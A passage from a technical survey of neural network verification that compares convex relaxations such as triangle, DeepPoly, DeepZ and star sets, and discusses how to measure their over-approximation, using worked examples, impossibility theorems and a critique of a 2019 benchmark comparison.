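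The difference is larger when the input set is a ball, which limits the Euclidean size of a change instead of the change in each pixel. Enclosing an n-dimensional ball in a box multiplies the largest distance from the centre by √n, which is 28 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. An earlier method, SDP-CROWN, adds an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the coordinates, which fits poorly after a weight matrix has rotated and stretched the ball. Chiu and colleagues instead keep the image of the ball under the weight matrix, which is exact for the inputs of the first layer's neurons.

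On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks (CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs), the new verifier raised verified accuracy by 17% to 57.5% over earlier methods. Verified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust. If the new verifier is sound, every image that only it could verify had been a false alarm under the earlier methods.

### Relaxing several inputs or neurons together

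Every convex relaxation that considers only one neuron's v and y must contain the triangle. Salman and colleagues (2019) called this limit the convex relaxation barrier and found in experiments that it can be severe. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) overcomes this limit while still treating one neuron at a time. It relates y directly to all the neuron's inputs x_1, …, x_n, rather than only through v = w·x + b.

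The triangle relaxation adds impossible outputs to a network that computes the larger of two numbers as max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + max(0, x_1 − x_2). For inputs between 0 and 1, the true maximum output is 1. Let v = x_1 − x_2 and y = max(0, v). Since v lies in [−1, 1], the relaxation gives y ≤ (v + 1)/2. The upper bound on the output is then (x_1 + x_2 + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1. At that point v is 0, so the true value of y is 0, but the relaxation allows 0.5 because it includes the straight line between the ReLU's values at v = −1 and v = 1.

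The joint relaxation is the convex hull of all points (x, y) over the box of inputs. Its lower bounds are the familiar y ≥ 0 and y ≥ w·x + b. For the upper bounds, let a_i be the end of input i's range at which w_i x_i is smallest and c_i the end at which it is largest. For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the value of v when the inputs in I are at a_i and the rest are at c_i. Each pair of a set I and a further input j with ℓ(I) ≥ 0 and ℓ(I ∪ {j}) < 0 gives one bound:

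y ≤ Σ_{i∈I} w_i(x_i − a_i) + ℓ(I)(x_j − a_j)/(c_j − a_j)

In the example, a_1 = 0, c_1 = 1, a_2 = 1 and c_2 = 0. The pairs are I = {1} with j = 2, and I = {2} with j = 1. Both have ℓ(I) = 0, so the last term is zero and the bounds are y ≤ x_1 and y ≤ 1 − x_2. The second bound gives x_2 + y ≤ 1, which is exact. The triangle's upper bound is the average of these two bounds.

A neuron with d nonzero weights can have up to ⌈d/2⌉ · C(d, ⌈d/2⌉) such bounds. That is 2 for the maximum of two numbers, but about 3 × 10^15 for a neuron with 50 inputs, as in the later layers of an ACAS Xu network. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that an algorithm can find the bound that a given point violates most, in time proportional to the number of inputs, so a solver can add bounds as it needs them instead of listing them all. They also prove that, at some points, the triangle's upper limit exceeds the joint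 one by an amount that grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs. In their experiments, a fast method that applies these bounds through back-substitution verified more images than the best possible method limited to triangles.

The relaxation is the tightest possible when the neuron's inputs fill a box, but the outputs of a previous layer usually don't fill one. For the neuron z, with h_1 and h_2 each in [0, 1], the joint bounds are z ≤ h_1 and z ≤ h_2. Even when combined with h_1 + h_2 ≤ 1, these bounds allow z = 0.5, the same excess as with the relaxed star.

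Multi-neuron relaxations instead bound several ReLUs jointly. The joint convex hull of x, h_1 and h_2 includes the equation h_1 − h_2 = x, which holds for every x, but two separate triangle relaxations don't imply it. At x = 0 they allow h_1 = 0.5 with h_2 = 0, so a later neuron that computes h_1 − h_2 − x gets the range [−0.5, 0.5] instead of 0. Both methods give the same triangular set of pairs (h_1, h_2), so comparing only these pairs would miss the improvement.

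The precision of a multi-neuron relaxation depends on which neurons it groups. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, note that k-ReLU, the first such relaxation, groups up to k unstable neurons with their own inputs. The network for max(x_1, x_2) has only one unstable neuron, so k-ReLU returns 1.5 for every k. A relaxation that also includes the stable neuron carrying x_2 finds the exact value of 1.

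Joint bounds for all neurons take a lot of computation. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute them for only a few neurons and use adjustable single-neuron bounds for the rest. They choose the neurons with the rules that branch-and-bound verifiers use to decide where to split, which already select neurons whose single-neuron bounds are too loose. They added the method to the verifier Marabou and tested it on local robustness queries for fully connected MNIST networks. The new version solved 49% more queries than the basic one and reduced the running time by 17%. These figures reflect both tightness and speed, so they don't measure how much of the over-approximation the joint bounds removed.

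### Which functions can be analysed without loss

Two networks that compute the same function can have different excess. For example, |x| equals both h_1 + h_2 and −x + 2·max(0, x). DeepPoly with slope 0 gives the exact range [0, 1] for the first formula but [−1, 1] for the second. The triangle is exact for both. Theorists have therefore asked whether at least one network for a given function allows exact bounds.

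Baader and colleagues call an analysis precise if its lower and upper bounds equal the true ones for every input box. For functions with a single input, the answer depends on the method:

| Continuous piecewise linear function of one input | Intervals | DeepPoly and triangle | Multi-neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone (never changes direction) | yes | yes | yes |
| Convex | not always | yes | yes |
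| Any | not always | open in 2023 | yes |

"Yes" means that at least one network for each function of that kind has a precise analysis, though other networks for the same function may not. The function |x| is convex but not monotone, and no ReLU network for it has a precise interval analysis. Rewriting the network can narrow the interval result [0, 2] from the small example, but it can't make the analysis exact on every box.

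With two or more inputs, even the triangle fails for some simple functions. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for max(x_1, x_2) has a precise triangle analysis. Their proof takes any such network and considers a small region around a point where x_1 = x_2. If the point is well chosen and the region is small enough, every ReLU either stays stable or switches exactly on the line x_1 = x_2. The network can then be replaced by a linear term plus one multiple of max(0, x_1 − x_2) without loosening the analysis. This is the formula with the bound of 1.5, so the original network can't be precise either. The exact range of max(x_1, x_2) on a box is still easy to compute, because the function increases in both inputs and so its minimum and maximum are at two corners of the box.

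Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider the points −2, 0 and 2 with the labels −1, 1 and −1. The network 1 − h_1 − h_2, which computes 1 − |x|, gives all three the right sign and is robust to any change smaller than 1. On the interval [−r, r] around 0, interval analysis gives a lower bound of 1 − 2r, so it proves the label only for r below 0.5.

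Mirman and colleagues prove that no ReLU network allows interval analysis to verify all three points for every radius below 1. Such a network would have to be 0 at both −1 and 1, where the positive and negative regions meet. They show that if a network takes the same value at two points, the output range that interval analysis computes for some smaller interval strictly between them also includes that value. Here the value is 0, so the analysis can't prove that the output is positive on that smaller interval, even though the output is positive there.

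The impossibility theorem is consistent with a 2020 approximation theorem that Baader and colleagues cite. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any error ε > 0, some ReLU network has interval bounds within ε of the true bounds on every box. In the three-point problem, this means that for each radius below 1, such as 0.99, some network lets interval analysis prove robustness at that radius. The impossibility theorem only rules out a single network that works for all of these radii. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) studies interval analysis of networks that compute with floating-point numbers.

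Mirman and colleagues offer their result as an explanation for the gap between certified robust accuracy, then about 60% on CIFAR-10, and ordinary accuracy above 95%. The impossibility theorem alone is weak support for this, because the loss it guarantees can be arbitrarily small. Their second theorem sets a more substantial limit, but only for networks with one hidden layer. If points lie 2 apart on a line and their labels alternate, no such network lets interval analysis prove a robustness radius of α for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points. With nine points, for example, interval analysis cannot prove a radius of 0.5 for all of them, although a network with one hidden layer can classify them all with a true radius of 1.

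Multi-neuron relaxations also have a limit, which Mao and colleagues call the universal convex barrier. In the two-neuron example, a second layer could compute m = h_1 − max(0, h_1 − h_2), which is the smaller of h_1 and h_2 and therefore always 0. The best convex set for the first layer still contains the point (0.5, 0.5), where m would be 0.5. A method that relaxes one layer at a time can't remove this point later, even if it treats all neurons in each layer jointly, so its upper bound for m is at least 0.5.

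Multiplying the output by a large enough weight makes the error arbitrarily large. Relaxing several layers jointly would solve this case, but extra layers that pass h_1 and h_2 on unchanged can separate the two steps again. Mao and colleagues use this construction to prove that a relaxation covering any fixed fraction of the layers below 100% has unbounded error on some networks. They extend the result to sigmoid and tanh, and checked their proofs with the proof assistant Lean. These are worst-case results about specially constructed networks, so they don't show how large the error is on a trained network.

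For any ReLU network and a fixed input polytope, there is provably an equivalent network on which the best layer-by-layer relaxation gives exact bounds. The construction appends layers that cut off every value outside the true output range. Building it requires knowing the exact bounds already, so it cannot be used to find them.

Splitting the input set is more practical. If x is restricted to [0, 1], then h_2 = 0 and the exact set of pairs is a single segment, which is convex. The same holds for [−1, 0], and in both halves the bound for m is exactly 0. Mao and colleagues prove that the best layer-by-layer relaxation becomes exact once, in each part, the set is convex after every layer. This can happen while some neurons are still unstable, whereas a branch-and-bound procedure with single-neuron relaxations may have to split on all of them. In the worst case over splitting orders, the multi-neuron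 version never needs more parts, and for some networks it needs exponentially fewer than a version that uses DeepPoly.

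## Ways to measure the excess

In the |x| network, the exact set of hidden-value pairs (h_1, h_2) consists of two segments. The triangle relaxation encloses them in a triangle, DeepZ in a hexagonal zonotope, and interval analysis in a square. Whether the zonotope or the square has more excess depends on the measure.

Let R be the exact reachable set and S an over-approximation of it. Some measures compare R and S as shapes, while others concern only the property the verifier has to prove.

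### Volume ratio

The volume ratio is vol(S)/vol(R), which for two outputs is a ratio of areas. Changing the units of an output multiplies both volumes by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

The ratio is undefined for the two neurons because their exact set, the two segments, has area 0. The triangle has area 0.5, the square 1 and the zonotope 1.25. Larger networks can have the same problem. A ReLU network maps each linear piece of the input set to a polytope with at most as many dimensions as there are inputs, so the exact set always has volume zero if the network has fewer inputs than outputs. A hidden layer narrower than the output has the same effect.

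The zonotope's area comes from a formula in *Analytical Volume Analysis for the Finite-time Controllable Region* (2022). For a zonotope in n dimensions, the formula adds up the absolute values of the determinants of every set of n generators. It assumes coefficients between 0 and 1, so for coefficients between −1 and 1 the result must be multiplied by 2^n. The three pairs of generators in the example have determinants of 0.125, 0.125 and 0.0625, and four times their sum is 1.25. With m generators there are C(m, n) determinants to compute. DeepZ can give an ACAS Xu network's five outputs a zonotope with 305 generators (one per input and one per neuron), which requires about 21 billion determinants.

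No known method avoids this growth in general. Chalkis, Emiris and Fisikopoulos (2019) note in *Practical volume estimation by a new annealing schedule for cooling convex bodies* that computing the volume of a polytope or zonotope is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem. Deterministic programs work only up to around 15 dimensions. Their randomised method estimated the volume of a random zonotope with 100 dimensions and 200 generators in less than 10 hours.

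Sampling also handles the overlaps between the pieces of R. If S is a box, a program can draw random points from it and use linear programming to check whether each point lies in at least one star. The fraction of points that do estimates vol(R)/vol(S). This method needs many more points when R is much smaller than S, because few of them land in R.

The volume ratio is often large when there are many outputs. Suppose R is a box and S is a box 5% wider in every dimension. With the five outputs of an ACAS Xu network, the volume ratio is 1.05^5, or about 1.28. With the 100 outputs of a CIFAR-100 classifier, it is 1.05^100, or about 131. The error per output is the same, so raw volume ratios from networks with different numbers of outputs are not comparable.

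*Volesti* (2020), a software package for estimating volumes, uses the d-th root of the ratio, (vol(S)/vol(R))^(1/d), where d is the number of dimensions. This gives 1.05 for both boxes. But the root can be close to 1 even when one output has a large error. If S is twice as wide as R in one of 100 outputs and exact in the other 99, the root is about 1.007, even if the property depends only on that output.

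The root also helps interpret published figures. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) compares its grid-based method, RoVer-CoRe, with NNV 2.0 on a system controlled by a neural network. Both tools compute the states from which the system could hit an obstacle within a given time. NNV's sets had 1.9 to 3.2 times the volume of RoVer-CoRe's, and the ratio grew with the length of time analysed. The sets have three dimensions, two for position and one for angle, so the cube roots of these ratios are about 1.24 and 1.47. RoVer-CoRe's sets are also approximations, so these figures do not measure NNV's excess over the exact sets.

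A small volume is only an advantage if S contains R, because leaving out real outputs also makes a set smaller. *ConDR* (2026) deals with this for sets learned by a neural network, which may miss some dangerous states. Before comparing volumes, it adjusts the threshold that defines each set until every method meets the same limit on the share of dangerous states missed. On one collision-avoidance problem, ConDR's sets were then smaller than those of the earlier methods. On a second one, the volumes differed by at most 0.0003 of the state space.

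### Hausdorff distance

The Hausdorff distance measures how far S extends beyond R at its worst point. Its general definition takes the larger of two numbers, the greatest distance from a point of S to the nearest point of R and the greatest distance from a point of R to the nearest point of S. The second number is zero for a sound verifier, because S contains R. That leaves

d(S, R) = max over s in S of the distance from s to R.

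*Computational Aspects of the Hausdorff Distance in Unbounded Dimension* (König, 2014) also gives an equivalent definition, the smallest ρ for which R covers S when enlarged by ρ in every direction.

With Euclidean distance, the triangle scores 0.5 because its point (0.5, 0.5) is 0.5 away from both segments. The zonotope also scores 0.5, and the square scores 1 because of its corner (1, 1). Unlike the volume ratio, this measure still works when R has no volume.

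However, a single point determines the score, so the triangle and the zonotope tie at 0.5 although the zonotope has 2.5 times the area. Rasmussen, Rieger and Webster (2018), in *Approximation of reachable sets using optimal control and support vector machines*, score two methods by their Hausdorff distance to the true reachable set. The sets these methods compute can also leave out parts of the true one, so both numbers in the definition of the Hausdorff distance are needed. On a nonlinear system with two state variables, refining the grid from a spacing of 0.8 to 0.7 increased one method's distance from 0.391 to 0.655. The optimiser made more errors on this system than on the paper's other example, and an error at one point can change the score.

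The distance also depends on the units. For outputs in metres and radians, someone has to decide how many radians are equivalent to one metre. The number of outputs matters too, though less than for volume. If R is a box with sides of length 1, and S has the same centre and sides 5% longer, the Euclidean distance is 0.056 in five dimensions and 0.25 in 100. If distance is instead the largest difference in any one coordinate, it is 0.025 in both cases.

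The time needed to compute the distance between two convex polytopes depends on how they are stored. König proves that it is polynomial if both are stored as lists of corners. The distance to a convex set is a convex function, so it is largest at a corner, and a program only has to check the corners. If at least one polytope is stored as a list of inequalities, the problem is NP-hard in general. Converting inequalities to corners doesn't solve this, since a box in n dimensions has 2n faces but 2^n corners.

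The corner rule fails when R is not convex. All three corners of the triangle are in the exact set, so checking only the corners gives a distance of 0 instead of 0.5. König cites an algorithm for unions of simplices (triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts), but the exponent in its running time grows with the dimension of the simplices.

A faster alternative is to compute an upper bound. *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (Sadraddini and Tedrake, 2019) gives a linear program that can confirm that one polytope contains another when both have the same form as star sets, although it sometimes fails to confirm a containment that holds. The smallest ρ that passes this test is an upper bound on the distance from S to a single star. The bound for the nearest star is also valid for the union, but it can be loose. For example, the triangle is at distance 1 from each of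 the two segments alone, but at distance 0.5 from their union.

### Width in chosen directions

A verifier's bound in direction c is h_S(c) = max {c·y : y ∈ S}, called the support function of S. The exact bound M(c) is the support function of R, so the excess in that direction is h_S(c) − M(c). Adding the excess in the opposite direction gives the difference between the two widths:

[h_S(c) + h_S(−c)] − [M(c) + M(−c)].

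*Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (2020) calls this difference the "excess width" for interval analysis and proves an upper bound on it. The bound is the product of the input set's width, the norms of the weight matrices, and a constant for the activation function, which is 1 for ReLU. For the full |x| network on [−1, 1], with the largest row sum as the norm, the bound is 4. The actual excess width is 1, the difference in length between [0, 2] and [0, 1], so the bound can't replace a comparison with the exact range.

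Width is usually the geometric measure that takes the least computation. Each bound on S takes one linear program for a star and a simple sum for a box or a zonotope. For example, the zonotope's range of h_1 + h_2 is its centre value, 0.5, plus or minus the sum of |c·g| over its generators g, which is also 0.5. The exact width requires two exact bounds per direction, not the full reachable set.

The result depends on which directions someone chooses. Measured only along the two axes, the square has no excess at all, since h_1 and h_2 each really do range over [0, 1]. The diagonals give different results:

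| Set | Area | Hausdorff distance to the exact set | Width of h_1 + h_2 | Width of h_1 − h_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact set | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Triangle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Zonotope | 1.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

We can prove that h_1 + h_2 is at most 1.5 using the zonotope, but not using the square. The zonotope's upper bound on h_1 − h_2 is also 1.5, so we need the square to prove that h_1 − h_2 is at most 1.2. The square is tighter by area and the zonotope is tighter by Hausdorff distance, so their ranking depends on the measure.

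The triangle is at least as good as both in every column because it lies inside both. If one over-approximation contains another, the larger one never scores as tighter on any of these measures. Two measures can rank a pair of sets in opposite orders only if each set includes points the other excludes, which is common when the sets come from different methods.

Testing more directions doesn't reveal every kind of excess, because exact bounds describe only the convex hull of R. The triangle is that hull, so it has zero excess width in every direction, even though the network can't produce any of the outputs in its interior.

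### Gap in the worst-case margin

The margin of a classifier at an input is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any wrong label. The exact worst-case margin m* is the smallest margin over the input set, and the network is robust on that set if m* is positive. A verifier computes a lower bound m on m*, and the gap m* − m measures how conservative the verifier is for this property.

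*Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) uses a formulation that also covers other properties. Each property has the form J(f(x)) ≤ 0 for every x in the input set, where J returns a single number. J* is the largest value of J(f(x)) over that set, and the excess is the verifier's upper bound minus J*. If J* is unknown, subtracting the largest sampled value of J(f(x)) instead gives an upper bound on the excess.

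The classifier 1 − |x| from the three-point problem has to keep its output positive around 0. On [−r, r], its exact minimum is 1 − r and the interval bound is 1 − 2r, so the gap is r. At r = 0.4, the interval bound is 0.2 and the proof succeeds. At r = 0.6, the exact minimum is 0.4, which is still positive, but the interval bound is −0.2, which causes a false alarm.

A gap of 0.6 does not prevent verification if the exact margin is 5, so a gap is hard to interpret without the margin. The gap also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 10 makes the gap ten times as large without changing any classification. Dividing the gap by the width of the exact range removes this dependence on scale.

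Computing m* requires one exact bound for each wrong label, or 99 for a classifier with 100 labels. This takes much less computation than finding the full reachable set, though computing each bound is still NP-hard in the worst case.

### Ratio of certified to exact radius

One measure of excess is the certified radius divided by the exact radius. For a sound verifier, this ratio lies between 0 and 1, and 1 means no excess. For the network 1 − |x| at x = 0, the exact radius is 1. Interval analysis certifies a radius of 0.5, so its ratio is 0.5. DeepZ bounds h_1 + h_2 by r, which is exact, so its ratio is 1.

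The ratio has no units and doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Some papers report its inverse. For example, *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) reports a two- to threefold gap between its bounds and the exact values on small networks, which is a ratio between a third and a half.

The exact radius takes a long time to compute. According to *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), Reluplex can take several hours to find it for one input to a network with 300 neurons. Newer solvers are faster, but *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* proves a limit for the case where the ℓ_1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) measures the change to the input. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm, and therefore no fast verifier, can approximate the radius to within a factor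 of 0.99 ln n on every network, where n is the number of neurons.

Over several images, the mean ratio of certified to exact radius can differ from the ratio of the mean radii. For example, if the exact radii of two images are 0.1 and 0.01, and a verifier certifies 0.05 and 0.01, the mean ratio is 0.75. The ratio of the mean radii is about 0.55, because the image with the larger exact radius has more weight in that calculation.

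The search for the certified radius can also underestimate a verifier. A proof for one value of δ covers every smaller value, since the smaller input sets lie inside the larger one. But a binary search is reliable only if the verifier itself succeeds on all the smaller sets. DeepPoly's usual rule switches a neuron's slope between 0 and 1 as the neuron's bounds change, so DeepPoly can succeed at one δ and fail at a smaller one. The search may then return too small a radius.

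### Share of safe properties proved

One measure divides the number of properties the verifier proves by the number that are actually safe. The remaining safe properties are false alarms, unless the verifier ran out of time. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues use "false negative" for a failure to certify real robustness, which makes a verifier less useful. In ConDR's comparison, the term means a dangerous state that the set leaves out, which makes the verifier unsound.

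With exact verdicts for the denominator, the share is useful in practice because it measures how often the verifier proves a property that is true. But it depends on how close the test properties are to being false. If the properties require h_1 + h_2 to stay below 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8, the triangle and the zonotope prove all three and the square proves none. If the thresholds are 2.1, 2.5 and 3, all three sets prove every property. If the first group bounds h_1 − h_2 instead, the order reverses, and the square proves all three while the zonotope proves only the one at 1.8.

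When two verifiers both prove every property in a test, the share can't distinguish them, but the margin gap still can.

### Exact set, convex hull or smallest box

The measures so far compare S with the exact set, which no interval method can match here, because an interval method always returns a box. A fairer target for such a method might be the smallest box that contains R. For a method that returns convex sets, it might be the convex hull. The choice changes the Hausdorff distances in the example. In the last row, each set's own smallest enclosing box takes the place of the set:

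| Target | Triangle | Zonotope | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact set | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Convex hull | 0 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Smallest enclosing box | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |

The square is the worst of the three against the exact set and the hull, but has no excess against the box. The hull has area 0.5, so the volume ratio can also be used here. The ratios to the hull's area are 1 for the triangle, 2 for the square and 2.5 for the zonotope.

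When R has positive volume, its hull H divides the volume ratio into two factors:

vol(S)/vol(R) = vol(S)/vol(H) × vol(H)/vol(R).

The second factor is the same for every convex method, so only the first reflects the method's own looseness. For example, if R fills a quarter of its hull and S has 1.5 times the hull's volume, the total ratio is 1.5 × 4 = 6, and any convex set containing R would have a ratio of at least 4.

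Whether the second factor also affects the user depends on the unsafe region. Suppose the unsafe region is where both outputs are at least 0.4. The network never reaches it, because one of the two outputs is always zero. But every convex over-approximation contains the triangle, which contains (0.4, 0.4), so every convex method raises a false alarm. The triangle would score perfectly against the hull and still be too large to prove that the network never reaches the unsafe region.

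When the unsafe region is a single inequality c·y ≥ t, the hull of the exact set R reaches it only if R does, because both have the same largest value of c·y. Local robustness combines several such regions, one for each wrong label, and a verifier can check them separately, so the hull is a fair target for robustness. For property 3 of ACAS Xu, the exact set is a safer target because the unsafe region requires four inequalities to hold at once, and the hull can reach it even if the exact set doesn't.

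The targets also differ in how much computation they need. The smallest box needs two exact bounds per output, or ten for an ACAS Xu network. The hull needs exact bounds in every direction, and Tjandraatmadja and colleagues point out that finding the tightest relaxation of a whole network is no easier than the original verification problem. Even the box can take too long if an algorithm needs one at every layer. An earlier method computed exact boxes by solving several MILPs per layer. *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) uses bounds from CROWN instead and reports much better scalability with little loss of accuracy. Work on training networks for interval analysis also uses the smallest box, in a ratio called propagation tightness.

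A verifier can also be compared with the best result that its class of methods can achieve. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, computed this optimum for relaxations that treat each neuron separately, which took more than 22 CPU-years. The best possible relaxation did not significantly narrow the gap between existing verifiers and PGD, an attack that searches for misclassified inputs. A verifier can therefore be close to the optimum for its class and still leave most of that gap open, which a comparison with the optimum alone would not show.

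### Choosing between geometric and property-based measures

If the property is known and the analysis ends with the network's output, a measure tied to the property is usually better. Excess on the side of S facing away from the unsafe region can't cause a false alarm, but the volume includes all of it. A robustness proof for a classifier with 100 labels depends on 99 differences between scores, and the 100-dimensional volume gives little information about any of them. The margin gap is also defined when R has no volume.

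Geometric measures are more useful when the properties to be verified aren't all known yet. An engineer may compute one set and check many requirements against it, including some written later. A set that is tight only in the direction of the first requirement could be too loose to verify the others.

They also matter when S becomes the input to another calculation. *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Gates, Newton and Gatsis, 2023) analyses a platoon of nine vehicles over five time steps and defines the tightest over-approximation as the polytope with the least volume. Its algorithm computes a box for each vehicle's distance error, speed and acceleration, and uses these boxes as the input sets for the next step. A safety requirement might cover only the distance between vehicles, but excess in speed becomes excess in distance one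 step later, and a measure tied to distance would miss it at first.

Excess accumulates in the same way in the comparison between RoVer-CoRe and NNV. The paper attributes the growing volume ratio to NNV enclosing the set in a box at every step. A tighter setting of NNV avoids these boxes by following each piece of the set separately. Its volume was still 2.04 times as large after one second, and beyond about that point the number of pieces made the calculation infeasible.

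Even in a feedback loop, volume weights all directions equally, although the next step may enlarge errors in some directions and shrink them in others. If the system's equations are known, widths in the directions that the next step enlarges predict later excess better than volume does. In the two-neuron example, a next layer that computes h_1 + h_2 passes on the square's excess and removes the zonotope's, and a layer that computes h_1 − h_2 does the opposite.

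## What comparisons with exact results have found

In 2019, Tran and colleagues compared three over-approximation methods with exact results: their approximate star method and their own versions of DeepZ and DeepPoly. They compared verdicts on ACAS Xu networks and certified radii on image classifiers. The approximate star method did best on both, but by very different margins.

### False alarms on ACAS Xu

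The ACAS Xu test has 17 combinations of network and property, and the exact star method proved all 17 safe. Reluplex, which works differently, also proved all 17 safe within its 24-hour limit, so the ground truth does not depend on a single program. Every "unknown" from an approximate method was therefore a false alarm. The table gives the number of cases each method proved, with the properties numbered as in the 2019 paper.

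| Property | Cases | DeepZ version | DeepPoly version | Approximate star | Exact star |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 11 | 4 | 5 | 11 | 11 |
| All | 17 | 5 | 6 | 16 | 17 |

The DeepZ version raised 12 false alarms, the DeepPoly version raised 11, and the approximate star version raised 1. These totals depend heavily on the mix of properties. If the test had contained only property 2, the DeepZ and DeepPoly versions would have proved nothing.

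The approximate star was certain to do at least as well as the other two, so the experiment's new information is the size of its advantage. For a neuron with given input limits, the triangle lies inside both DeepZ's parallelogram and DeepPoly's region. This smaller set gives the next layer's neurons narrower limits, which shrink their triangles too. The approximate star's final set therefore always lies inside the other two, barring a software error.

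Tran and colleagues also plotted the reachable sets for two of the networks. Every method proves the property on one network, but the DeepZ and DeepPoly sets are visibly too large on the other. The plots include no volume, Hausdorff distance or width to quantify how much larger these sets are than the exact one.

### Certified radii on image classifiers

The second test used the five MNIST networks. For one image of the digit 1, Tran and colleagues searched for the largest radius that each method could certify.

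| Hidden layers | Neurons | DeepZ version | DeepPoly version | Approximate star | Exact star |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 140 | 0.00248 | 0.00255 | 0.00269 | 0.0036 |
| 5 | 250 | 0.0046 | 0.0051 | 0.0055 | timed out |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.0045 | 0.0049 | 0.0053 | timed out |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | timed out |
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.0019 | 0.0019 | 0.0019 | timed out |

On the 140-neuron network, the certified radii are 69%, 71% and 75% of the exact radius. The exact value has only two significant digits, so the 75% could be anything from 74% to 76%.

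The approximate star's advantage over the DeepPoly version is much smaller here than on ACAS Xu, where it avoided 10 of the DeepPoly version's 11 false alarms. The DeepPoly version falls short of the exact radius by 0.00105, and the approximate star closes 0.00014 of that gap, or about 13%. The two results are compatible because a small gain in tightness can remove many false alarms if the sets only just overlap the unsafe regions.

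Where the exact method timed out, the table can still give an upper limit on the share of the exact radius that a looser method certified, because the exact radius is at least as large as any certified one. On the 250-neuron network, the exact radius is at least 0.0055, so the DeepZ version certified at most about 84% of it. On the 1,000-neuron network, the limit for that version is 85%. The table gives no such limit for the approximate star, because no method in the test certified a larger radius.

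The ties on the last two networks are weak evidence that the methods are equally tight with one hidden layer. The search had a tolerance of 0.0001, which is 7% of 0.0015 and 5% of 0.0019. On the 140-neuron network, where the tolerance was ten times finer, the approximate star's radius was 5.5% larger than the DeepPoly version's. The coarser search could miss a difference of that size. The methods can also differ with one hidden layer. In the two-neuron example, DeepZ gives h_1 a lower bound of −0.5 and the triangle gives 0.

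*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* reported ratios of a third to a half in 2018, and the 2019 ratios were 69% to 75%. The two sets of ratios come from different networks and different ways of computing bounds, so the difference between them does not measure progress.

### How fair the 2019 comparison was

Tran and colleagues reimplemented DeepZ and DeepPoly in NNV so they could plot the sets. Gagandeep Singh, who co-developed both methods, explained them and helped run the original program, ERAN, but the counts of 12 and 11 false alarms come from the NNV versions.

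The DeepPoly version finds each neuron's limits by solving linear programs, whereas the original substitutes bounds backwards through the layers. This should not affect tightness if both use the same linear bounds. Each neuron has only one lower and one upper bound, so minimising a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons means putting every neuron with a positive weight on its lower bound and every neuron with a negative weight on its upper bound, whatever values the earlier layers take. Backward substitution does this one layer at a time, so it finds the same minimum as the linear program.

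The original algorithm sets the slope of the lower bound to 0 or 1, whichever gives the smaller area between the bounds. The 2019 paper illustrates the method with the lower bound y ≥ 0, which has slope 0. If the NNV version always used that slope, it would be looser than the original at neurons whose input range is mostly positive, which could explain some of its 11 false alarms. Running the original program on the same 17 cases would show whether it does.

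The running times are less useful than the verdicts. The DeepPoly version took 5 to 6 seconds per case, about as long as the approximate star in most cases, and Tran and colleagues conclude that the two methods are comparable in speed. But both spend their time solving linear programs that the original DeepPoly does not need. The DeepZ version also avoids these programs, and it took about 0.1 seconds or less.

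The exact method ran on 90 processor cores and the approximate methods on one, which makes their speeds look closer than they are. On the network for which the paper gives single-core times, the exact method took 31 seconds on 90 cores and the approximate star method took 7.5 seconds on one, a ratio of about 4. With one core each, the ratio is about 106. The claim that exact stars are on average 19 times as fast as Reluplex has the same problem. On this network, Reluplex took 653 seconds, while the exact method took 790 seconds on one core.

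The samples are also small. The test covers 17 combinations of property and network, out of at most 135 for three properties and 45 networks. The exact radius comes from one image and one network. That network outputs a single number, expected to be from 0 to 9, whereas most classifiers output one score per label. Proving robustness therefore means showing that one number stays within a range, instead of showing that one score stays above nine others, so the ratio of certified to exact radius could be different for an ordinary classifier.

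These objections do not affect the finding that triangles prevented most false alarms in these 17 cases, because that finding does not depend on running times or the number of cores. The 75% figure is correct for one image but gives no basis for an average. The speed comparison between the approximate star and DeepPoly does not apply to the original DeepPoly.

### Sizes of reachable sets in feedback systems

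Zhang and Xu measured the sizes of reachable sets for systems with a neural controller. Their first example is a double integrator, whose state consists of a position and a velocity and whose controller sets the acceleration. They computed the set of states the system can reach after two time steps. The error in the table is the difference in size between the computed and exact sets, divided by the size of the exact set.

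| Method | Running time in seconds | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid zonotope (exact) | 0.146 | 0 |
| Constrained zonotopes (exact) | 0.312 | 0 |
| Reach-LP | 0.032 | 3.34 |
| Reach-LP, initial set split | 2.297 | 0.23 |
| Reach-SDP | 108.77 | 0.79 |
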